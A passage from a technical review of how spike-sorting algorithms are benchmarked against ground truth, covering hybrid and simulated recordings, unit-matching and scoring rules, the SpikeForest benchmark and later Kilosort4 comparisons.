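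Scaling each added spike by a random factor gives the sorter a stretched cloud of points, as bursts do. But in a real burst the later spikes are smaller, whereas random scaling can make the first spike the smallest or shrink an isolated spike. Such data therefore don't realistically test a sorter that uses the timing between spikes to merge clusters from the same bursting cell. Random scaling also changes only the size of a spike, not its shape.

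### Spikes that ignore their neighbors

Random spike times leave out most of the coordination between cells. The review *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* notes that synchronized activity can produce overlapping spikes and make sorting less accurate. In the invented example above, about 118 of the 3,000 added spikes overlapped with spikes from one independent neighbor. If a shared input made the neighbor fire with one in five added spikes, about 600 would overlap. A hybrid test with independent spike times would then underestimate the problem that Harris and colleagues saw during sharp waves.

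Pachitariu and colleagues reproduce part of this coordination by tying each added neuron's rate to the host's activity, measured in 100-millisecond steps, so more of the added spikes fall in busy periods. Within each step, however, the added neuron fires independently of its neighbors, so the method does not reproduce synchrony at the scale of single spikes. The Allen Institute pipeline does not adjust the rate, which its developers list as a limitation. The pipeline also places added neurons without regard to the density of real ones, and uses templates that may come from other brain regions.

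### When the test and the sorter share a motion estimate

Added spikes have to move with the real ones if the probe drifts, but the experimenter can only estimate the drift. Garcia and colleagues warn that this can make the test circular. Suppose the tissue moved by 12 micrometers, but the experimenter estimates 8 and moves the added spikes by that amount. A sorter that uses the same estimation method also corrects by 8, which lines up the added spikes perfectly but leaves the real ones 4 micrometers off. A sorter that correctly adjusts by 12 would line up the real spikes but misplace the added ones, so it would get a lower score.

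Garcia and colleagues recommend using the same motion correction for all the sorters in a comparison, possibly before sorting begins. The main comparison in the Allen Institute pipeline was fairly safe from this bias, because both sorters were versions of Kilosort with the same drift-correction strategy, and the pipeline had estimated the motion with a different program. Pachitariu and colleagues avoided the issue by choosing host recordings that hardly drifted, so their hybrid test can't measure how well a sorter handles drift.

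A second difficulty is that a template changes shape as it moves, so the experimenter has to interpolate the new shape from the old one. Pachitariu and colleagues tried this on four real neurons observed at several depths. Interpolation predicted the spike shape well for two of them but poorly for the other two, whose spikes reached fewer electrodes. So a hybrid neuron whose spikes reach few electrodes may change shape incorrectly as it drifts, even if the motion estimate is perfect.

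### The rest of the host

As in a paired recording, the other neurons remain unknown, so a hybrid test can't show how many units are spurious or how many host neurons the sorter missed.

Partial ground truth also cannot test every step of a sorter separately, as Garcia and colleagues point out. A spike detector, for example, should find all the spikes in the recording, and the added ones are a small minority. If it reports an event that isn't one of the added spikes, it may have correctly detected a spike from a neuron in the original recording.

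Fournier and colleagues used another method to put several known neurons into one recording. They took paired recordings from tetrodes, made eight copies of each with different time shifts, and placed the copies side by side as if from one 32-electrode probe. Each combined recording contained eight known neurons with real spikes, including their natural variation. But each copy had its own four electrodes, so spikes from different copies could overlap in time without mixing on the same electrode. This makes them easier to separate than real overlapping spikes.

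### Real spike shapes on artificial noise

If researchers generate the background as well as the added spikes, they know the complete ground truth. The simplest way is to keep spike templates from real recordings and simulate only the background. Pachitariu and colleagues built theirs from noise that is stronger at low frequencies, plus many small spikes from units too weak to count as single neurons.

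They then built a more elaborate simulation to test drift. Among more than 500 recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, they found 11 in which the probe had moved gradually over at least 40 micrometers, the distance after which the electrode layout repeats. As the probe moved, its electrodes sampled each neuron's electric field at many depths. The researchers averaged the spikes separately for every 2 micrometers of depth to get templates that change with position as real spikes do. This gave them 597 sets of templates.

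Each simulated recording lasts 45 minutes and contains 600 known neurons. Another 600 units with mostly smaller spikes serve as background. The spike trains come from real units, with the intervals between spikes shuffled. Those units fired 12.6 times a second on average, so each simulation contains about 20 million known spikes, compared with 8,748 for the most active neuron that Allen and colleagues recorded with a pipette. Each simulation takes about 20 minutes to generate.

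Shuffling the intervals between spikes keeps short ones as common as in real data, but it breaks up longer firing patterns and removes coordination between cells. The simulated spikes also don't shrink after a short interval, as real ones can. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the candidate units because their spike shapes changed too much between the two ends of the depth range, probably for reasons other than drift. This made the simulated drift cleaner, but a sorter has to handle such neurons in a real experiment.

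The selection problem from hybrid data returns here too. All the spike shapes come from neurons that pyKilosort had found.

### Simulating the cells themselves

Biophysical simulations need no donor, because they compute the shape of the spike from a model of the cell. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *SimSort*, give a clear example. They used 206 published models of neurons from the cortex of young rats, covering 30 cell types. Each model divides the cell into many small compartments, and the voltage Vₙ in compartment n follows

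Cₙ dVₙ/dt = gₙ,ₙ₊₁(Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ) − gₙ₋₁,ₙ(Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) − Σⱼ Iₙ⁽ʲ⁾

Here Cₙ is the compartment's capacitance, the g terms are its electrical connections to the compartments on either side, and the Iₙ⁽ʲ⁾ are currents through ion channels and from outside sources. The charge that builds up in a compartment equals what flows in from its neighbors minus what leaves through the membrane.

Zhang and colleagues injected random current into each cell body to make the neuron fire. They then calculated the voltage at each electrode from the resulting membrane currents, using the formula for φ(r, t) from the beginning of this report. They made 8,192 recordings, each with a virtual tetrode and five neurons in a cube 100 micrometers wide.

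The spike shapes follow from each cell's anatomy and ion channels, so they vary with cell type and electrode position without anyone specifying them by hand. But the simulation replaces input from other cells with random current, and it ignores the effect of the voltage outside a neuron on that neuron. The simulated neurons are also very sparse. Rey and colleagues estimate that about a hundred neurons lie within 50 micrometers of an electrode, which implies roughly 190 in a cube 100 micrometers on a side.

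MEArec computes templates from detailed cell models and combines them with spike times and positions that the user controls. MEArec and ViSAPy add noise that is correlated between electrodes, with parameters taken from real data. BioNet simulates large networks of model neurons, so spike times can arise from the connections between cells instead of from a random number generator. This can produce realistic synchrony if the network model is right, but it takes much more computing.

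Pachitariu and colleagues doubt that the simulated spikes have realistic shapes. They compared how long spikes lasted and how far they spread along the probe in an earlier biophysical simulation and in a real recording, and concluded that the simulated spikes lay outside the range of real neurons. The earlier study had found that Kilosort2 returned many spurious units on that simulation. Pachitariu and colleagues reran the test at normal speed and at double speed, which halves the duration of each spike, and attributed the spurious units to the unrealistic shapes. They develop Kilosort, so they had an interest in this conclusion. But Garcia and colleagues, who develop competing sorters, accept the criticism of the shapes and explain that almost all the cell models come from experiments on tissue outside the body, where neurons behave differently.

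The simulated spikes must be at least partly realistic, though. Zhang and colleagues trained a sorter only on their simulated recordings, and it also worked well on hybrid recordings with real spike shapes.

### A fast generator with drift built in

Garcia and colleagues gave up some biological detail for speed. Their generator is part of SpikeInterface, an open-source Python package for spike sorting, and produces a recording on demand without saving it to disk. For each neuron it draws a basic spike shape u(t), a sum of decaying exponentials with random parameters. The template at electrode k is then proportional to

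dₖ^(−p) · u(t − dₖ/v)

where dₖ is the distance from the neuron to the electrode, p sets how quickly the spike weakens with distance, and v is the speed at which it travels. The generator treats the cell as a randomly tilted, elongated ellipsoid when it computes dₖ, so the spike spreads farther in some directions than in others.

The standard test recording lasts 30 minutes and has 500 neurons and 384 channels in a Neuropixels layout. Firing rates range from about 0.1 to 30 spikes a second. To add drift, the generator moves the neurons along a chosen path and recomputes their templates from the formula at each position, so it doesn't have to estimate the motion or interpolate the templates. The generator can also use templates from a library, but then it has to interpolate them.

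Simulation allows two experiments that are impossible with a pipette. First, because the drift is optional, researchers can make a still and a moving version of a recording with the same neurons and spike times. Any difference in a sorter's score then comes from the motion or from the attempt to correct it. Garcia and colleagues used this comparison to identify drift as the major bottleneck. Second, researchers can test one step of a sorter at a time, such as by giving the clustering step the true spike times or the matching step the true templates.

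The simulated noise is simple. By default it is Gaussian, optionally with correlations between electrodes, and the recordings contain no slow brain waves. All the neurons sit 5 to 40 micrometers in front of the probe. Real tissue has many more cells farther away, whose spikes are too small to sort but still look like spikes. A sorter that tends to group such spikes into spurious units may therefore make fewer of these errors on simulated data than on real recordings.

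Testing a sorter on simulated recordings can also be circular if developers used the same simulation to design the sorter. Garcia and colleagues built a new sorter, Lupin, from the components that did best on recordings from their generator. When Lupin beat Kilosort4 on recordings from the same generator, they called the result "somewhat expected". They also ran Lupin on three real recordings, but the correct sorting of those was unknown.

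### Comparing the three kinds of data

*SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* estimates that hybrid and simulated recordings can include 10 to 100 times as many neurons with known spike times as paired recordings. The table below compares the three kinds of data.

| | Paired | Hybrid | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known neurons per recording | usually 1 | 1 to about 100 | all of them, often hundreds |
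| Realistic | the neuron, its neighbors and the noise | the host's neurons, noise and drift | only what the model includes |
| Artificial or unusual | pipette near the cell, mostly anesthetized animals, short recordings | shape, size and timing of the added spikes | everything, though some simulations use real templates and spike intervals |
| Cost | a difficult experiment for each neuron | no new experiment, but many runs of the sorter | low for templates plus noise, high for detailed cells and networks |
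| Errors it can reveal | missed and false spikes of the known neuron, splits of it, merges that involve it, failure to find it | the same errors for each added neuron, at any chosen spike size or firing rate | all types, including spurious units and the total number of missed neurons |
| Errors it cannot reveal | spurious units, and missed or merged neurons elsewhere in the recording | spurious units, missed host neurons, and errors due to bursts or synchrony that the added spikes lack | errors due to anything the model leaves out |

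## Matching units to neurons and scoring them

Every ground-truth test ends with two lists of spike times, one for the known neurons and one for the sorter's units. The sorter numbers its units arbitrarily, so a program first has to work out which unit, if any, corresponds to each known neuron. Most benchmarks do this similarly, but differences in the details can change which sorter ranks first.

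### Counting shared spikes

A sorter rarely reports a spike at exactly its true time, so the experimenter chooses a tolerance and counts a true spike as found if the unit has a spike within that time of it. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, which describes a public benchmark of ten sorters, uses a tolerance of 1 millisecond. SpikeInterface's *Comparison module* defaults to 0.4 milliseconds, and Pachitariu and colleagues used 0.2. For muscle recordings, *MyoGen* allows 5 milliseconds for electrodes inside the muscle and 12.5 for electrodes on the skin.

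SpikeForest found that the exact tolerance made little difference to its results. It can matter, though, if a sorter marks spikes at a slightly different moment from the ground truth. If a sorter detects every spike but marks each one 0.3 milliseconds late, all of them match at a tolerance of 0.4 milliseconds and none match at 0.2. The tolerance also has to stay below half the refractory period, because otherwise two spikes of one neuron could both match a single spike in the unit.

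Benchmarks also differ in how they score double detections. SpikeForest counts each true spike at most once, so if a unit contains the same spike twice, the extra detection counts as a false spike. Pachitariu and colleagues count a spike as false only if no true spike is within 0.2 milliseconds of it, so they don't count the extra detection as false.

### Precision, recall and accuracy

Suppose a neuron fired N times, a unit contains M spikes, and m of the neuron's spikes have a match in the unit. The three usual scores are

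precision = m / M

recall = m / N

accuracy = m / (N + M − m)

The denominator of the accuracy is the sum of the matched spikes (m), the missed spikes (N − m) and the false spikes (M − m). Accuracy can also be calculated from precision and recall, since 1/accuracy = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, so it is never higher than the lower of the two.

Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times and the sorter returns a unit of 900 spikes, 800 of which are the neuron's. Precision is 800/900, or 0.889, and recall is 800/1,000, or 0.80. Together, the neuron and the unit have 1,100 distinct spikes, so accuracy is 800/1,100, or 0.727. An imperfect score doesn't show that a better sorter is possible, because even a classifier trained on the true labels makes errors on some neurons.

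Suppose the sorter splits the neuron into units of 600 and 400 spikes, with no false spikes in either. The larger unit has a precision of 1, but its recall and accuracy are both 0.60. If the sorter instead merges all 1,000 spikes with 500 from a second neuron, recall is 1, while precision and accuracy are both 0.667. The table also includes the score Pachitariu and colleagues use, which is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate.

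| Case | True spikes | Spikes in unit | Shared | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | 1 − FP − FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some missed, some false | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 0.889 | 0.80 | 0.727 | 0.689 |
| Split, larger unit | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Split, smaller unit | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Merge, first neuron | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
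| Merge, second neuron | 500 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The split and the merge have similar accuracies but affect later analysis differently. The SpikeForest team points out that low precision can make two neurons seem to interact when they don't, or make a neuron seem to respond to a stimulus that only its neighbor responds to. Low recall mainly makes a neuron's firing rate look too low, though it can also create false correlations. This is why the SpikeForest website lets users switch between the three scores.

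Some papers, such as *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings*, use the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2m / (N + M). The unit in the first example has an F1 of 0.842 and an accuracy of 0.727. F1 equals 2 × accuracy / (1 + accuracy), so both scores always rank individual units in the same order. But a threshold of 0.8 is easier to reach with F1, because an F1 of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.667.

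None of these scores depends on when the errors happened. Garcia, Buccino and Yger (2022), in *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?*, found that most of the sorters they tested had an average accuracy of about 0.95 on simulated data. They warn that this average does not show what kind of errors remain, and that the errors could be concentrated where spikes overlap. To check, they had to compute recall separately for spikes within 2 milliseconds of another neuron's spike.

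### Choosing the unit for each neuron

To match units to neurons, the program computes the accuracy, which SpikeInterface calls the agreement score, for every pair. The score is 1 if the two lists of spikes are the same and 0 if they share none. Unrelated neurons have some agreement by chance. With a tolerance of 1 millisecond, two independent neurons have an agreement of about 0.02 if each fires 20 times a second, and about 0.10 if each fires 100 times a second.

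SpikeForest then uses the best-match rule, which matches each neuron to the unit with the highest agreement, even if another neuron is matched to the same unit. Pachitariu and colleagues do the same with their own score, but consider only the 40 units closest to the neuron along the probe.

The alternative is one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the highest total agreement while using each neuron and each unit at most once. *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* (Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2020) offers both rules for comparisons with ground truth. Anyone who matches the latents of a sparse autoencoder to known features has to choose between the same two rules.

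The two rules score the merge in the table differently. The best-match rule assigns the merged unit to both neurons, with accuracies of 0.667 and 0.333 and a mean of 0.5. One-to-one matching assigns it only to the first neuron. If the unmatched second neuron counts as zero, the mean falls to 0.333.

One-to-one matching counts each of the unit's spikes only once, but it makes the second neuron look undetected. The best-match rule shows the merge because it matches both neurons to the same unit, but it gives the sorter partial credit twice for one bad unit.

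Neither rule represents the split well. Both match the neuron to the unit of 600 spikes and leave the unit of 400 out of its score. The neuron therefore scores the same as if the sorter had missed those 400 spikes. But a user could repair the split by merging the two units, and could not recover missed spikes.

The two rules give different results only for neurons that the sorter found poorly. If a neuron and a unit have an agreement above 0.5, they share more than half of the neuron's spikes and more than half of the unit's. As long as the sorter assigns each spike to only one unit and the neurons rarely fire together, neither can then reach 0.5 with any other unit or neuron. By default, SpikeInterface's one-to-one matching discards pairs below 0.5. The choice of rule therefore hardly affects how many neurons a sorter finds with high accuracy, but it can change the mean accuracy.

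To recover what a single match leaves out, Buccino and colleagues sort the units into classes:

- A well-detected unit has an agreement above 0.8 with its neuron.
- A redundant unit has an agreement above 0.2 with one neuron but isn't its best match. The unit of 400 spikes is an example.
- An overmerged unit has an agreement above 0.2 with two or more neurons, like the merged unit in the table.
- A false positive unit doesn't reach 0.2 with any neuron.

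These thresholds are adjustable, and they can mislabel a unit. If a sorter merges a neuron's 1,000 spikes with all 200 spikes of a quieter one, the merged unit's agreement scores with the two neurons are 0.833 and 0.167. The unit counts as well detected, and nothing indicates that it also contains a second neuron's spikes. A fragment with 150 of a neuron's 1,000 spikes counts as a false positive unit, even though all of its spikes come from that neuron.

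### Choices that change the ranking

SpikeForest summarizes each sorter by its mean accuracy over all neurons above an SNR cutoff, set to 8 by default, and by the number of neurons with an accuracy above 0.8, whatever their SNR. These two measures can rank sorters differently. Suppose one sorter scores 0.75 on each of ten neurons with large spikes, while another scores 0.95 on six and 0.30 on four. The first has the higher mean, 0.75 against 0.69, but only the second has any neurons above 0.8. In SpikeForest's results, SpyKING CIRCUS was among the best sorters on ten sets of recordings by mean accuracy but ranked much lower by the number of accurate units.

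The SNR cutoff also removes any credit for finding neurons with small spikes, but without a cutoff the mean includes many neurons that no sorter could find. *High performance sorting of motor unit action potentials with EMUsort* describes a similar problem in muscle recordings, where the researchers had to decide which units to count before computing a score.

Pachitariu and colleagues avoid some of this by plotting all the neurons' scores from highest to lowest. Garcia and colleagues also plot ranked accuracies in their 2026 benchmark, next to the number of units in each class. Such a curve shows how many neurons pass any given threshold. But Pachitariu and colleagues order the neurons separately for each sorter, so two sorters may have similar curves while succeeding on different neurons.

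Unmatched neurons can also affect a comparison. If a sorter finds half the neurons with an accuracy of 0.95 and misses the rest, its mean accuracy is 0.95 over the matched neurons and 0.475 over all of them. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* compares Kilosort4 with the older Kilosort2.5 on 4,800 added neurons. Kilosort4 had higher precision over all the neurons but slightly lower precision on the neurons that both sorters found, probably because unmatched neurons count as zero and Kilosort4 had fewer of them. It matched 3,652 neurons with an accuracy of at least 0.2, compared with 3,046 for Kilosort2.5.

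The choice between accuracy and the score used by Pachitariu and colleagues can also reverse a ranking. Their score is precision + recall − 1, which equals accuracy when a unit has only missed spikes or only false ones, and is lower than accuracy when it has both. For example, the first unit in the table has a higher accuracy than a unit with 700 of the 1,000 true spikes and no false ones (0.727 versus 0.70), but a lower score (0.689 versus 0.70).

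Near a threshold, the choice of scale can decide whether a neuron counts as found. A unit with 10.5% false spikes that misses 10.5% of the true ones has an accuracy of 0.81 but scores 0.79 on the other scale. So the number of neurons "above 0.8" in one benchmark is not quite comparable with the number in another.

Some sorters crash or take too long on some recordings. Leaving those recordings out can inflate a sorter's mean, because it may have crashed on the difficult ones, as happened in SpikeForest. Counting them as zero can make a generally good sorter look bad. SpikeForest instead estimates the missing score with a linear regression on the scores of sorters that finished every recording.

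Suppose a sorter scores 0.9 on three recordings and crashes on a fourth, where the regression predicts 0.5. Its mean is 0.9 if the crash is left out, 0.675 if it counts as zero, and 0.8 if the predicted score is used. Using the prediction is reasonable for judging the algorithm, but a scientist whose recording makes the sorter crash gets no units. SpikeForest doesn't use predictions when it counts neurons scoring above 0.8, so a crashed run adds nothing to that count.

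### Why extra units cost nothing

Under the best-match rule, a unit affects the score only if it is some neuron's best match. In a paired recording with one known neuron, a sorter that returns 300 units scores the same as one that returns 30 if their best units are equally good. Extra units can even raise the score, because each is another chance to match the neuron well. Precision doesn't correct for this, because it accounts only for false spikes within the matched unit.

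When the ground truth is incomplete, penalizing every unmatched unit would be wrong, because many of them may be real neurons. SpikeInterface's *Spampinato mice retina mea252ch pair recording*, a worked comparison on the retina data of Yger and colleagues, therefore uses a setting that marks the ground truth as incomplete.

When every neuron is known, the extra units are easy to count. Buccino and colleagues ran Kilosort2 on a simulated recording of 250 neurons. It detected 245 of them (98%) well, but it returned 415 units, of which 147 were false positives. Only 59% of the units it returned were well detected. A best-match score would not have revealed the false positives, whether or not the simulation's spike shapes caused them.

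The count also depends on which units are eligible. Kilosort2 can discard units whose estimated contamination, based on refractory period violations, exceeds 20% of their spikes. This step reduced the number of false positive units from 147 to 93, but the number of well-detected units only from 245 to 241. Pachitariu and colleagues apply a similar filter in their benchmark and count a spurious unit only if it passes. The filtered output is closer to what a careful user would keep, but it gives lower counts than the raw output.

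### What one error does to a small sample

SpikeForest gives every neuron equal weight when it averages accuracy, however many spikes the neuron fired. One set of paired recordings from Neto and colleagues has only 15 known neurons, and only 11 of them have spikes large enough for any sorter to find. According to the SpikeForest team, a single split or merge can shift the mean accuracy for this set by as much as 0.05 and decide which sorter ranks first.

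If an error lowers one neuron's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.20, the mean over 15 neurons falls by 0.75/15, or 0.05. Splitting a perfectly sorted neuron into two equal units lowers that mean by 0.5/15, or about 0.03. If the mean covers only the 11 sortable neurons, it falls by about 0.045. In a simulation with 600 known neurons, the same split lowers the mean by less than 0.001.

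## Comparing sorters on a shared benchmark

Before 2020, most comparisons of spike sorters appeared in papers that introduced a new one. Each paper used its own recordings, scoring methods and settings, so readers could not combine the results or check whether the authors had run the competing sorters properly. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* tried to fix this by running ten sorters on one public collection of recordings and scoring them all the same way.

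### How SpikeForest worked

The collection has 650 recordings from eleven laboratories, with about 35,000 known neurons. The team grouped the recordings into thirteen study sets, each with one type of recording from a single source. Most sets contain paired or simulated recordings. For one set, which has no ground truth, the team compared the sorters with three manual sortings of a tetrode recording from rat hippocampus. They included this set because neuroscientists asked for it.

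Nearly all of the 35,000 neurons are simulated. The collection includes 174 separate paired recordings with one known neuron each, about half a percent of the total. (Another 100 recordings are single channels taken from paired ones.)

Each sorter runs in a container, a software package that includes the operating system and every library the program needs. Anyone can download the container, the recording and the settings, and repeat a run. The team kept each sorter's settings the same across all recordings and did not correct the output by hand. Many laboratories do correct it, so the scores may underestimate what a sorter and a skilled person can achieve together. The team skipped manual correction because they expected it to become impractical as probes grow, and because they wanted results that others could reproduce.

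A full analysis took only three to four hours on a computer cluster, partly because most of the recordings last about ten minutes. The team could therefore rerun it whenever a developer changed a sorter.

Even so, running other people's software was difficult. An eleventh sorter, YASS, performed so badly that the team suspected an installation problem. They contacted its authors without success and left it out. The original Kilosort and Kilosort2 crashed more than any other sorter and failed on every recording in one simulated study set. If a paper promoting a new sorter reported such failures, readers might mistake them for weaknesses of the competing algorithms.

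### No sorter won everywhere

Four sorters were each among the most accurate in at least six study sets, judged by mean accuracy over neurons with an SNR above 8.

| Sorter | Study sets where it was among the best | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| SpyKING CIRCUS | 10 | ranked much lower by number of neurons with an accuracy above 0.8 |
| IronClust | 8 | especially good on simulated and drifting recordings; never crashed |
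| Kilosort2 | 6 | stayed accurate for some neurons with small spikes; returned the most spurious units on simulated data |
| MountainSort4 | 6 | especially good on single electrodes and tetrodes |

How well a sorter worked depended heavily on the type of probe. Tridesclous was among the best on the retina recordings and on two simulated study sets, but much less accurate on most of the others. Four sorters could not process single-electrode recordings.

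The choice of threshold also mattered. Kilosort2 had a higher mean accuracy than the original Kilosort, especially on paired recordings. But on simulated data, particularly from tetrodes, the original found more neurons with an accuracy above 0.8. The SpikeForest website therefore lets users change both cutoffs and see the new results.

Reviewers worried that ten-minute recordings might not represent experiments that last for hours, so the SpikeForest team simulated recordings of 5 to 80 minutes and ran nine sorters on them. Without drift, accuracy hardly changed with duration. When the simulated probe moved by 20 micrometers over the 80 minutes, accuracy generally fell as the recordings got longer, and only IronClust, Kilosort and Kilosort2 seemed fairly robust. The main collection provides little evidence about this effect because only three of its simulated studies were designed to test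 drift.

### Precision and recall on real and simulated data

The reviewers also asked SpikeForest to report false and missed spikes separately, which led to what may be its most useful finding. Precision was generally much lower than recall for most sorters on the paired recordings, but it was often higher than recall on the simulated ones.

For example, suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times in a paired recording, and the sorter's best-matching unit contains 1,300 spikes, 950 of them from that neuron. Recall is 0.95 and precision is 0.73. In a simulation, the best match for a neuron that also fires 1,000 times contains 850 spikes, 840 of them correct, so recall is 0.84 and precision is 0.99. A developer who has only the simulation would try to recover the 160 missed spikes, perhaps by lowering the detection threshold. On the real recording, that change could add more false spikes to a unit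 that already contains 350 of them.

The SpikeForest team suspects that the simulations do not reproduce the firing and noise of real recordings, but it did not test what was missing. The background may be part of the problem, because several of the simulations use Gaussian noise in place of signals from the many distant or rarely active neurons in real tissue.

Errors in the ground truth could also contribute. If the pipette misses some of a neuron's spikes, a sorter that finds them appears to have made false detections. The manually sorted recordings had the same pattern of low precision, perhaps because the people sorting them were cautious about which spikes they included. But pipette errors probably don't explain the whole difference, because the paired recordings come from several laboratories and spikes are usually easy to detect with a pipette.

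The finding shows that a sorter's typical errors on simulated data can differ from those it makes on real data, even when the simulation includes detailed models of cells. Mean accuracy would not have revealed this difference. The finding doesn't prove that simulations rank sorters wrongly.

### Developers who tune on the test data

Authors who test their own method can favor it without meaning to, because they know how to set it up and may choose simulations that include the problem it solves. SpikeForest reduced this bias, but its team was not neutral. James Jun had helped develop IronClust and JRCLUST, Jeremy Magland and Alex Barnett had worked on MountainSort4, and Samuel Garcia had worked on Tridesclous. Some of the test data also came from work on particular sorters. For example, one simulation had already been used to develop JRCLUST and IronClust, and another came with Kilosort2.

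The team sent early results to the developers of all ten sorters in mid-2019, and several used them to improve their programs. At the reviewers' request, the published table marks four sorters that developers had optimized on SpikeForest data: HerdingSpikes2, IronClust, SpyKING CIRCUS and Tridesclous.

Such tuning is useful if the changes also help on other recordings. If they help only on the test data, the sorter is overfitted and its score is too high. Organizers can make overfitting harder by keeping the right answers private and scoring the results that developers submit. But then outsiders can't examine individual errors or check the ground truth. Keeping the answers private also works less well if developers submit many times, because they can learn a little about the answers from each score. SpikeForest published everything, though its team expects both approaches to be useful in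 the long run.

The team gave two reasons for expecting little overfitting. The first is that the collection is large and varied. It is hard to imagine how adjusting a few dozen settings could overfit 650 recordings when the same settings apply to all of them.

This is a good argument against fitting individual recordings, but the recordings are not independent. Those in one study set usually share a simulator or a laboratory, so a change that suits one simulator can raise the score on dozens of recordings at once. Developers can also redesign the algorithm, which gives them far more freedom than adjusting a few dozen settings does. Variety helps only if the recordings have different flaws. If most simulations leave out the same part of the real background, a sorter can score higher on all of them without getting better at sorting real data. The results for precision and recall suggest this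 is a real risk.

The second reason, that any manipulation would be obvious because all the code and settings are public, is only partly right. Readers could spot a rule written for one data set. But if a developer tries twenty sensible versions of an algorithm and keeps the highest-scoring one, the published code looks normal.

The team also argued that any such bias would be smaller than in papers that propose a single sorter. This seems right, because no developer chose all the data and anyone could rerun the analysis.

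Some later evidence also suggests that the rankings were not just the result of overfitting. When Pachitariu and colleagues tested sorters on new simulations in 2024, the strongest outside the Kilosort family were IronClust, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS, the same three that had done well in SpikeForest. The researchers develop Kilosort, so they had no reason to favor these three.

### How the benchmark went out of date

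The SpikeForest paper criticized earlier benchmark websites as unmaintained, but by 2026 SpikeForest had a similar problem. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* notes that nobody has added the more recent sorters, and calls the resulting picture "limited and outdated". Its first author, Alessio Buccino, was also an author of the SpikeForest paper. The Simons Foundation's page about the project still describes SpikeForest as "continuously-updating".

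The sorters have also aged. According to Garcia and colleagues, five of the ten that SpikeForest tested (Klusta, JRCLUST, IronClust, SpyKING CIRCUS and WaveClus) have had no code changes for at least two years. The original Kilosort and Kilosort2 depend on old versions of MATLAB that are difficult to use with current graphics processors. Containers preserve the old software but don't solve this problem.

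### Three newer comparisons

Three later studies cover some of the newer sorters. Two of them, one by Pachitariu and colleagues and one by the Allen Institute, were mentioned earlier. The third, *KIASORT* (Banaie Boroujeni, Womelsdorf and Kastner, 2026), introduced a sorter of the same name and tested it against Kilosort4.

| Comparison | Who ran it | Sorters | Main test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachitariu and colleagues, 2024 | developers of Kilosort4 | 11, including 5 versions of Kilosort | 300 hybrid neurons, and simulations with 600 known neurons each |
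| Allen Institute, August 2026 | a research institute that uses Kilosort | Kilosort2.5 and Kilosort4 | 4,800 hybrid neurons in 96 real recordings |
| Banaie Boroujeni and colleagues, June 2026 | developers of KIASORT | KIASORT and Kilosort4, plus the earlier results for other sorters | their own 64-channel simulations, and those made for Kilosort4 |

#### Kilosort4 and drift

Pachitariu and colleagues simulated six drift conditions, from no drift to a sudden 30-micrometer jump halfway through the recording. Kilosort4 did best in all six. It generally scored above 0.8 on 80–90% of the neurons, compared with about 50% for IronClust, the best sorter from another group. MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS did about as well as IronClust when there was little drift, but much worse when there was more. Kilosort4 returned about as many false positive units as the other sorters, so it didn't find more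 neurons simply by returning more units.

To make the comparison fairer, Kilosort4's developers tried a range of detection thresholds for the three strongest competitors and used whichever found the most neurons in one of the simulations. For IronClust and MountainSort4, the best threshold was the default. They left nearly all other settings at their defaults, which may favor Kilosort4 because its developers work mainly with data from Neuropixels probes, and the simulations imitate those probes. They used December 2022 versions of the competing sorters, some of which may have improved since.

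These results are consistent with SpikeForest. Kilosort2, IronClust and SpyKING CIRCUS had performed similarly on its paired recordings, and Pachitariu and colleagues also found that many sorters did equally well on large spikes without drift. The differences between sorters grew when neurons had smaller spikes or the probe moved, and short recordings from anesthetized animals rarely test these conditions.

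#### The Allen Institute's test of two Kilosort versions

The Allen Institute team needed to choose a sorter for its own experiments. It doesn't develop Kilosort, and Buccino is also an author of the paper that introduced Lupin, a competing sorter. Kilosort4 matched 76% of the added neurons, compared with 63% for Kilosort2.5, and its advantage was greatest for neurons with an SNR below 10. Kilosort4 took almost twice as long to run, but the institute had already made it the default in November 2024. The journal's editors, assessing an earlier version of the paper, called the evidence for the pipeline's performance "compelling".

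This result, from different hybrid data and real drift, supports the earlier claim that Kilosort4 is better than Kilosort2.5. It provides no evidence about how Kilosort4 compares with sorters from other groups.

The team also used its pipeline to test whether laboratories could save storage by discarding some detail from their recordings. Lossless compression with WavPack, a program designed for audio, made the files about 3.5 times smaller. Lossy compression made them 5.3 to 7.1 times smaller but slightly altered the voltages.

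| Compression | Reduction in file size | Neurons matched by Kilosort4, out of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| lossless | about 3.5 times | 3,612 |
| lossy, 3 bits per sample | 5.3 times | 3,513 |
| lossy, 2.5 bits per sample | 6.4 times | 3,475 |
| lossy, 2.25 bits per sample | 7.1 times | 3,405 |

At the strongest lossy compression setting, Kilosort4 lost about 6% of the neurons it had matched before. The team found no significant drop in performance for Neuropixels 1.0 and a small drop for Neuropixels 2.0, mainly among neurons with a low signal-to-noise ratio. Even with the strongest compression, Kilosort4 did better than Kilosort2.5 did on data without lossy compression.

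The two experiments also give a rough idea of how much the results depend on chance. Kilosort4 matched 3,652 neurons in the comparison with Kilosort2.5 and 3,612 in the lossless condition of the compression experiment, apparently because the team drew new random neurons and spike times. The gap of 606 neurons between the two sorters is far larger than this difference of 40. The effect of mild compression, 99 neurons, is closer to 40, but all four compression conditions used the same added spikes, which makes that comparison more reliable than the numbers alone suggest.

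#### When neighboring neurons drift differently

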